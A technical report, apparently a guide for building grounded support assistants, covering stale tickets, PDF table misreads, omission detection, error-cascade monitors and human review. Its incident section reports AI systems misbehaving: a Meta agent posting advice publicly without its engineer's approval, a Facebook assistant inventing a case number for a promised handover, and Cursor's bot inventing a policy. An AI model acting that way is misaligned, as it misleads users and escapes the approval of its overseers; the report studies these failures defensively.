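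Old tickets should rank low because they record what one person believed at the time. At Argonne, some tickets marked complete had not been resolved. Written records can also misstate the conversations they summarize. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some notes turned a guess into a fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A support worker's "probably a stuck valve" could become "stuck valve" in the ticket, and an assistant that repeated it would be faithful to the ticket while overstating the worker's certainty. The medical figures may not apply to support tickets, but they are a good reason to have an expert approve a ticket before it enters the collection.

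Manuals have faults too. Ha and Islam found that the figure names in an aircraft-engine manual don't match those in its parts catalogue. In the Cessna 172 manual, figure numbers restart in each chapter, so "Refer to Figure 201" is ambiguous once the passage is separated from its chapter heading. When a user reports such a fault, correcting the source helps every later answer, whereas a warning in the prompt may help only with that question. Someone with access to the collection can also plant a false document, and a grounding check will treat it like any other evidence.

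### Tables and diagrams that software misreads

A PDF file often stores where each character goes on the page, but not which row or column it belongs to. Software has to reconstruct the table, and on a scanned page it also has to recognise the characters. Suppose the 3.1 manual contains this table:

| Fault | Hold RESET for | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
| F11 | 10 s | Standby |
| F12 | 5 s | Immediate restart |

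If the software reads down the columns, the indexed text becomes "F11 F12 10 s 5 s Standby Immediate restart", and the model has to infer which entries belong together. If the software swaps the last two cells, the text will state clearly that the pump stays in standby after F12. A grounding check, even one that matches numbers, would pass an answer based on this text.

Errors like these can be hard to see. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows one system changing a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370 while keeping the correct amount in words. Another system dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a table but kept the surrounding labels and scores. Software could catch the first error by comparing the figure with the words, but that check would rarely work on a torque table, which usually gives each value only once.

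The best current extraction systems are good but still misread documents. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 configurations on 4,317 pages. The highest overall score was 90.1 out of 100, and the highest for tables was 94.6. One critical error, such as swapped column headers or a lost "not", is meant to lower a page's score by at least ten points, however long the page is, so the scores aren't percentages of correct cells. Older measures average over the whole page and can miss such an error. For one page, two outputs both scored 98.6 on an older measure, although one contained an invented table of percentages. On ParseBench-2, that output scored 58.7 and the other scored 100.

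Scores for charts ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several systems describe a chart by default without extracting its data, so a developer should check whether data extraction is turned on before indexing a manual. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 came within half a point of that product on tables. The researchers haven't yet tested how well the scores predict wrong answers.

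Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of extraction errors on answers in *OCR Hinders RAG*, but with software now about two years old. They collected 8,561 pages from seven fields, including manuals, and had people correct the extracted text. Small language models then answered 8,498 questions, once from the corrected text and once from the output of each of six extraction systems. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with the reference answer.

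| Where the answer is found | Corrected text | Best extraction system |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Tables | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Formulas | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Charts | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Extraction errors lowered the best system's overall score by 14%, with the largest drop on charts. Scores are low even with corrected text, so much of the shortfall comes from the search and the small models. When the researchers deliberately degraded the pages, severe extraction errors cut performance by nearly half. The system that reproduced the original characters most accurately didn't always produce the best answers, so a team should compare extraction systems on its own test questions.

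Newer studies disagree about how much the choice of software matters. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) reports a strong effect, although simple combinations of parsing and chunking often matched complex ones. *CroissantMiner* (2026) found little effect when extracting descriptions of datasets from 30 research papers. This may be because financial answers are often in tables, while much of a dataset's description is in ordinary sentences. In one of the 30 papers, an old font made the software replace letters with the wrong ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to process the result, which is a much safer failure than one changed digit.

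*ManuRAG* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of preparing a manufacturing textbook, which is technical but isn't a maintenance manual. GPT-4o answered 1,515 questions, and an automatic measure compared the claims in its answers with those in the book's official solutions.

| What GPT-4o received | Calculations | Multiple choice | Review questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, with step-by-step reasoning | 56.2% | 78.6% | 40.5% |
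| Raw text | 59.5% | 85.2% | 45.5% |
| Text with tables and formulas restored | 59.5% | 86.4% | 45.6% |
| Restored text plus written descriptions of figures | 62.0% | 87.6% | 45.8% |

Restoring the tables and formulas made almost no difference, and describing the figures added only 2.6 percentage points on calculations. But GPT-4o already did fairly well without the book, so the test is weak evidence of how an assistant would handle a company's unpublished torque tables. One version with a separate image search fell to 19.1% on calculations. A similar version reached 55.3%, so image search alone doesn't explain the drop. The weaker version's similarity score was 77.0%, compared with 87.7% for raw text, so a team relying on similarity could have missed how poorly it did on calculations.

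Another approach is to search pictures of the pages without extracting text. Ha and colleagues did this with the Cessna 172 manual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 400 test questions, and two maintenance researchers and two licensed technicians reviewed them.

| Type of question | Right page first | Right page among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
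| Cautions and safety | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| All | 69.0% | 93.4% |

Searching pictures avoids scrambled text, but diagrams remain difficult because they contain few words. One search for an instrument's installation drawing failed because the drawing's page didn't name the instrument. The questions came from the manual, so technicians' own wording may produce lower rates.

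Whichever method a team uses, a person should compare safety-critical tables with the original pages before launch. Software can help by extracting each table with two different systems and reporting every cell where the results differ. Software that splits a table into passages should repeat the headings, units and footnotes with each row, for example "F12; hold RESET for 5 s; after the reset, immediate restart".

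### What an answer leaves out

The Cessna study also contains clear examples of omission. For a question about removing a radio antenna, the search missed the page with the procedure and found the drawing on the next page. GPT-4.1 worked out plausible steps from the drawing but left out the manual's first step, "Set MASTER switch to OFF". In another case, the search found the start of an installation procedure but missed a caution three pages later because it treated every page as a separate document.

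A third answer correctly stated that the parts of two-piece fuel nozzles should stay together as matched assemblies, but left out the instruction not to mix parts from different nozzles. Its similarity score was 0.870, slightly higher than the 0.866 for an answer that gave exactly the right torque range, so the score can't be used to identify an incomplete warning.

A grounding check can't detect an omission, since there is no claim to score. Asking an LLM judge whether anything is missing doesn't help much. Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes by removing a known fact from some notes and adding or altering one in others. Eight judge designs scored each altered note and its original. They gave the altered note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs with added or changed content, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission, where 50% is chance. Rewording the prompt, combining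 several verdicts and optimising the prompt for better judgements didn't produce a usable detector.

It worked better to have a model list the facts established in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that covered the whole procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the separate checks would catch about 25 and raise 24 false alarms, while the single prompt would catch 37 and raise 56. Both methods missed most omissions, and both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. In the same way, a later mention of "the isolated motor" could hide a missing isolation step.

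A support team has an easier task, because the manual already sets out the procedure. An expert can mark the required steps, warnings and preconditions once, and software can reuse that list for every answer. If *A* is the answer and *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>*m*</sub> are the required points, an entailment model can calculate

completeness score = min<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*A* entails *q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

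This reverses the direction of a grounding check. If the answer leaves out only the isolation step, that point scores close to 0 and the answer fails. Software must also confirm that isolation comes before RESET, since the formula ignores order. The list must also come from the right document, because one made from the 2.x procedure wouldn't include isolation.

Deciding what an answer must include takes judgement. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing grading criteria, counts an answer as incomplete if it omits prerequisites or relevant safety considerations, but not if it omits caveats about actions the user didn't propose. Without such a limit, answers could contain so many warnings that technicians skip them. *KEO* (2025), a study of aviation maintenance, grades completeness and safety separately from correctness, practicality and clarity, but averages the five scores. An answer that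 scored 1 for safety, 2 for completeness and 5 for everything else would average 3.6 out of 5. An answer that omits a required lock-out step should fail whatever its other scores are.

Omissions may be common enough to justify this work. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found more omissions than hallucinations in answers to mental-health questions, especially when the user's message contained a long personal account. Support tickets often contain long accounts too, so completeness tests should include them. The team can also prevent some omissions by storing each procedure and its warnings as one unit, so that the retriever can't return the steps without the warnings.

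### Early errors that become sources

An assistant that works in several steps can make an error early and rely on it later. Suppose it reads an outdated ticket and notes that the pump runs firmware 2.x. It then searches the 2.x manual and writes a reset instruction from it. The instruction matches the manual, so a check on only the last step would not detect the error.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, tested CHARM, a monitor that looks for such errors while the assistant is working. At each step it calculates three warning scores from 0 to 1. The first, *e*, measures how poorly the evidence retrieved at the start supports the step's output. The second, *d*, measures how far the meaning has drifted, and the third, *c*, measures unexpected rises in the model's confidence. CHARM stops the process when

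0.4*e* + 0.4*d* + 0.2*c* ≥ 0.55.

The system can then repeat the search, return to the last sound step or pass the case to a person. The test used GPT-4o on multi-step general-knowledge questions. Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs, for example by replacing a retrieved document with a false one or deleting words such as "possibly".

| Check | Planted errors caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
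| The model reviews its own answer | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, on the final answer | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| RAGAS, on the retrieved documents | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| CHARM | 89.4% | 5.3% |

The comparison is uneven because CHARM's detection rate counts only errors flagged within one step of where they entered, and a check on the final answer can seldom do that. The planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In a small trial on 50 runs with natural errors, CHARM flagged 38. The other 12 had gone wrong only in the final step. When Mishra added three similar but false documents to each run in one test set, detection in that set fell from 91.2% to 84.1%, and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

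CHARM might not catch the firmware error, because it uses the first retrieved evidence as its reference. It also compares later steps with a summary of the top three results, in case the first is false, but three passages from the 2.x manual would agree with each other. CHARM is better suited to errors introduced after the search has returned correct evidence.

The assistant should confirm the model, firmware version and serial number before it searches for a procedure, preferably by reading them from the controller. It should also record whether each finding came from the equipment, a document or its own inference. If the firmware version turns out to be wrong, the assistant has to correct it, discard the passages and conclusions that depended on it, and search again.

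## What happens in service: recorded failures and human review

Public accounts of failures in service usually describe what an assistant told someone and what happened next, but rarely how the assistant worked. No account of the cases below mentions a grounding check, so it's unclear whether a check failed or the company never had one.

### Wrong replies that became public

In April 2025, the coding assistant Cursor began logging users out when they switched devices. One user asked support about it and got an email from "Sam", a bot, that described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Cursor had no such policy. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* reports that the company took three hours to correct the claim on Reddit, where users were already announcing cancellations. It said that customers could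 use several machines and that it was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes "a wave of cancellations" but gives no number.

It isn't known whether the bot searched any documents. If it did, a grounding check should have flagged the policy, since no genuine document could have supported it. The bot should have handed the case to a person, because the cause was probably a new bug that no help page covered yet. By December 2025, Cursor's chief executive reported that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). That figure doesn't measure how many answers were right.

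The best-known earlier case may not have involved a language model. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", and linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a partial refund. In the tribunal decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) notes that the airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the reply may have been scripted. Either way, comparing it with the linked page would have revealed the contradiction.

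In 2026, an engineer at Meta had an internal AI agent analyse a colleague's technical question on a company forum. The agent posted its reply publicly without the engineer's approval, and an employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta told the outlet that "no user data was mishandled" and that a disclaimer identified the reply as automated. The Information, which first reported the incident, had seen an internal report on it. The Verge's account doesn't describe the advice or any documents behind it.

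An Amazon engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and this contributed to one of several problems with the retail website in a single week. A grounding check would have passed the advice if it matched the wiki, but might have flagged it if the tool had misinterpreted the wiki.

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to a series of incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the real fault lay in systems that let one user's error spread too far.

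In a similar customer service failure that year, Facebook's support assistant told a user that it was passing his case to a person and gave him a case number, but no ticket existed (Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). When the user asked whether it had misled him on purpose, it replied that it "kinda" had, but the question was leading, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Checking the reply against help pages wouldn't have exposed the false number. The software should create the ticket itself, insert the number, and block any reply that promises a handover when no ticket exists.

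### Who is responsible for a chatbot's statements

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't settle whether a contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never submitted the terms it relied on. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court.

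A German court reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). Google's AI-written search summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made that connection. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. In the United States, *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes a legal argument, which is not a ruling, that customers can reasonably rely on a company's official chatbot.

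Both decisions suggest that a company shouldn't expect a link to the manual, or a note that AI makes mistakes, to free it from responsibility for a wrong answer, though neither decision concerned a repair instruction or an injury.

### A chatbot for 105 network engineers

News reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed and made public. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) gives a broader view of one assistant in real use. In 2025, engineers built a temporary network of about 700 devices for a technology exhibition in Tokyo. For two weeks, 105 of the engineers could use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1: 27 experts who led the project, 41 junior engineers and 37 specialists from equipment vendors.

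The chatbot could search the network's design documents, its operations guide and the previous year's device settings. It could also read support tickets and run commands on the devices, but the researchers had disabled changes to device settings. The published design doesn't include a grounding check.

The engineers rated 389 replies, 265 of them (68.1%) positively. The rate varied with the task:

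| Task | Rated replies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the network's status | 61 | 77.0% |
| Explaining technology | 84 | 70.2% |
| Analysing device settings | 161 | 68.9% |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7% |
| Managing the project | 32 | 50.0% |

Troubleshooting is the category closest to technical support, but 46 ratings are too few to establish that the chatbot was worse at it. The larger problem is that the engineers rated only 9.7% of the 4,007 replies. The share of all replies that were helpful could be anywhere from 6.6%, if every unrated reply was unhelpful, to 96.9%, if every one was helpful. Nakamura and Eguchi call the 68.1% of rated replies that were helpful a baseline and note that it resembles scores on coding benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure completed tasks, so the similarity doesn't make the ratings more reliable.

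In one recorded error, an engineer asked for basic settings for a Cisco 8000 router, and the chatbot assumed the wrong operating system and gave commands for it. A support assistant would make a similar mistake if it gave a 2.x procedure for a 3.1 pump. Of the 1,427 commands the chatbot ran on devices, 213 (14.9%) failed because of syntax errors. Devices reject such commands, so these mistakes are easier to notice than a valid command that answers a different question.

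When an engineer asked for the names of certain project leaders, which weren't in the chatbot's documents, the chatbot made them up. Another engineer asked which tickets belonged to a particular organisation. The chatbot could read the ticket system, but every ticket in its reply was fictitious, and the researchers couldn't find the cause.

The vendor specialists, who had received slides instead of a live introduction, rated only 14 of 32 replies positively. Nakamura and Eguchi think this was because the specialists didn't know what the chatbot could do. One specialist gave a device's network name and asked for its product name, but the chatbot had no list connecting the two. A short notice of what the assistant can look up may prevent some requests like this, but the assistant still has to refuse the rest.

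### Why fewer complaints can be misleading

An older randomised trial measured users' behaviour rather than their ratings. Peng, Swiatek and colleagues (2023), in *AI Revolution on Chat Bot*, studied a support bot that helped Microsoft's own developers with login and access problems. The software randomly assigned each session to the existing flowchart bot or to one that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to answer from the same documents. Users passed their question to an engineer in 7.9% of the 835 sessions that used a GPT bot and 17.1% of the 578 that used the flowchart bot.

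The trial is good evidence that the new bot reduced the engineers' workload, but it didn't measure whether the answers were correct. A developer who believed a wrong answer had no reason to contact an engineer. Because the trial counted sessions, a developer's first session could also count as a success if they gave up and returned later with the same problem.

Ratings have the same weakness, because users can only mark down the errors they recognise. A technician may approve the clear 2.x reset instruction before pressing the button. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and users rate one answer in ten. If they recognise 200 of the errors and believe the other 100, the errors produce about 20 negative ratings and 10 positive ones. If a new model also gives 300 wrong answers but users believe 100 more of them, the negative ratings fall to about 10 and the assistant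 appears to have improved.

### What to monitor after launch

A support team therefore needs several records, including one that doesn't depend on anybody noticing a problem.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Missing documents or needless caution | Questions the assistant should have refused |
| Flagged answers | Unsupported claims, or a sudden change after an update | Faithful answers from the wrong manual |
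| Repeat contacts about the same equipment | Fixes that didn't work | Users who gave up or went elsewhere |
| Corrections by staff | Errors, along with the right answer | Errors that staff overlooked |
| Random samples of answers that passed | Errors that nobody reported | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

Only the last record can show how many errors get past everything else. Suppose the check flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and experts find that 200 of the flagged answers are wrong. They then examine a random 300 of the 9,000 that passed and find that three are wrong, or 1%. That suggests about 90 of the 9,000 are wrong, so the check caught about 200 of 290 wrong answers, or 69%.

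This estimate is rough. By Wilson's formula, the error rate among the passed answers could be between 0.3% and 2.9%, or about 30 to 260 wrong answers, so the check might be catching between 43% and 87% of the errors. The experts also have to judge whether each answer was correct for the user's equipment, since comparing it only with the retrieved passages would repeat the grounding check. The team should examine a larger share of the answers about hazardous tasks and report those results separately.

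Some companies already sample this way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). The teams that used an LLM judge also had experts review the answers in which the judge had low confidence, plus a random share of the rest.

### How much a human reviewer can catch

Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners in 2025 and found that 74% used human checking to evaluate their systems, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 respondents and has a 95% confidence interval of about 57 to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't establish that people were the main safeguard, although the study's abstract suggests they were. The figure also includes checks during development, so it isn't the share of teams in which a person approves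 every answer.

The study shows that human review is common but does not report how many errors reviewers catch. There is little direct evidence on whether people in a hurry notice plausible technical errors. AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* argues that chatbots probably strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. AlgorithmWatch found no study of the effect on non-programmers and asked computer repair shops instead. Two shops hadn't seen customers who had followed a chatbot's bad instructions, but another had.

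The cases at Meta and Amazon show that technical knowledge isn't always enough to catch bad advice. In both, the advice affected the system only because a person acted on it. The Verge quotes Meta's spokesperson as saying that the engineer could have avoided the incident with "other checks". These two incidents can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody reports the times when an engineer spotted bad advice and ignored it.

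Reviewers can catch errors only in the answers the filter sends them. With the plain judge's error rates on RAGTruth, the filter would send 238 of 1,000 answers to a reviewer, including 43 of the 50 unfaithful ones. If the reviewer recognised 80% of those 43, about nine would still reach users, along with the seven the judge missed, for a total of about 16 of the 50. The 80% is an assumption, and reviewers may do worse after dismissing four false alarms in a row.

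A team can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the review queue and ensuring that the software never sends them to users. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors should include correct quotations from the wrong manual and procedures with a missing step. The team could also record the time spent on each answer to see whether reviewers miss more errors when the queue is long.

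The review screen can help reviewers by showing the user's equipment model and firmware version beside those the source covers, with the source open at the relevant passage. Comparing a reply with a passage is quick, but checking whether the passage applies to the user's equipment takes longer, and a reviewer under pressure will probably skip it.

The team should also limit the damage a mistake can do if a reviewer misses it. Several teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave their agents read-only access or tested changes in an isolated copy first. These measures don't help when a person carries out the instruction, as the engineers at Meta and Amazon did. For the pump, the equivalent is an interlock that keeps the motor from starting while the housing is open, even if the technician presses RESET.
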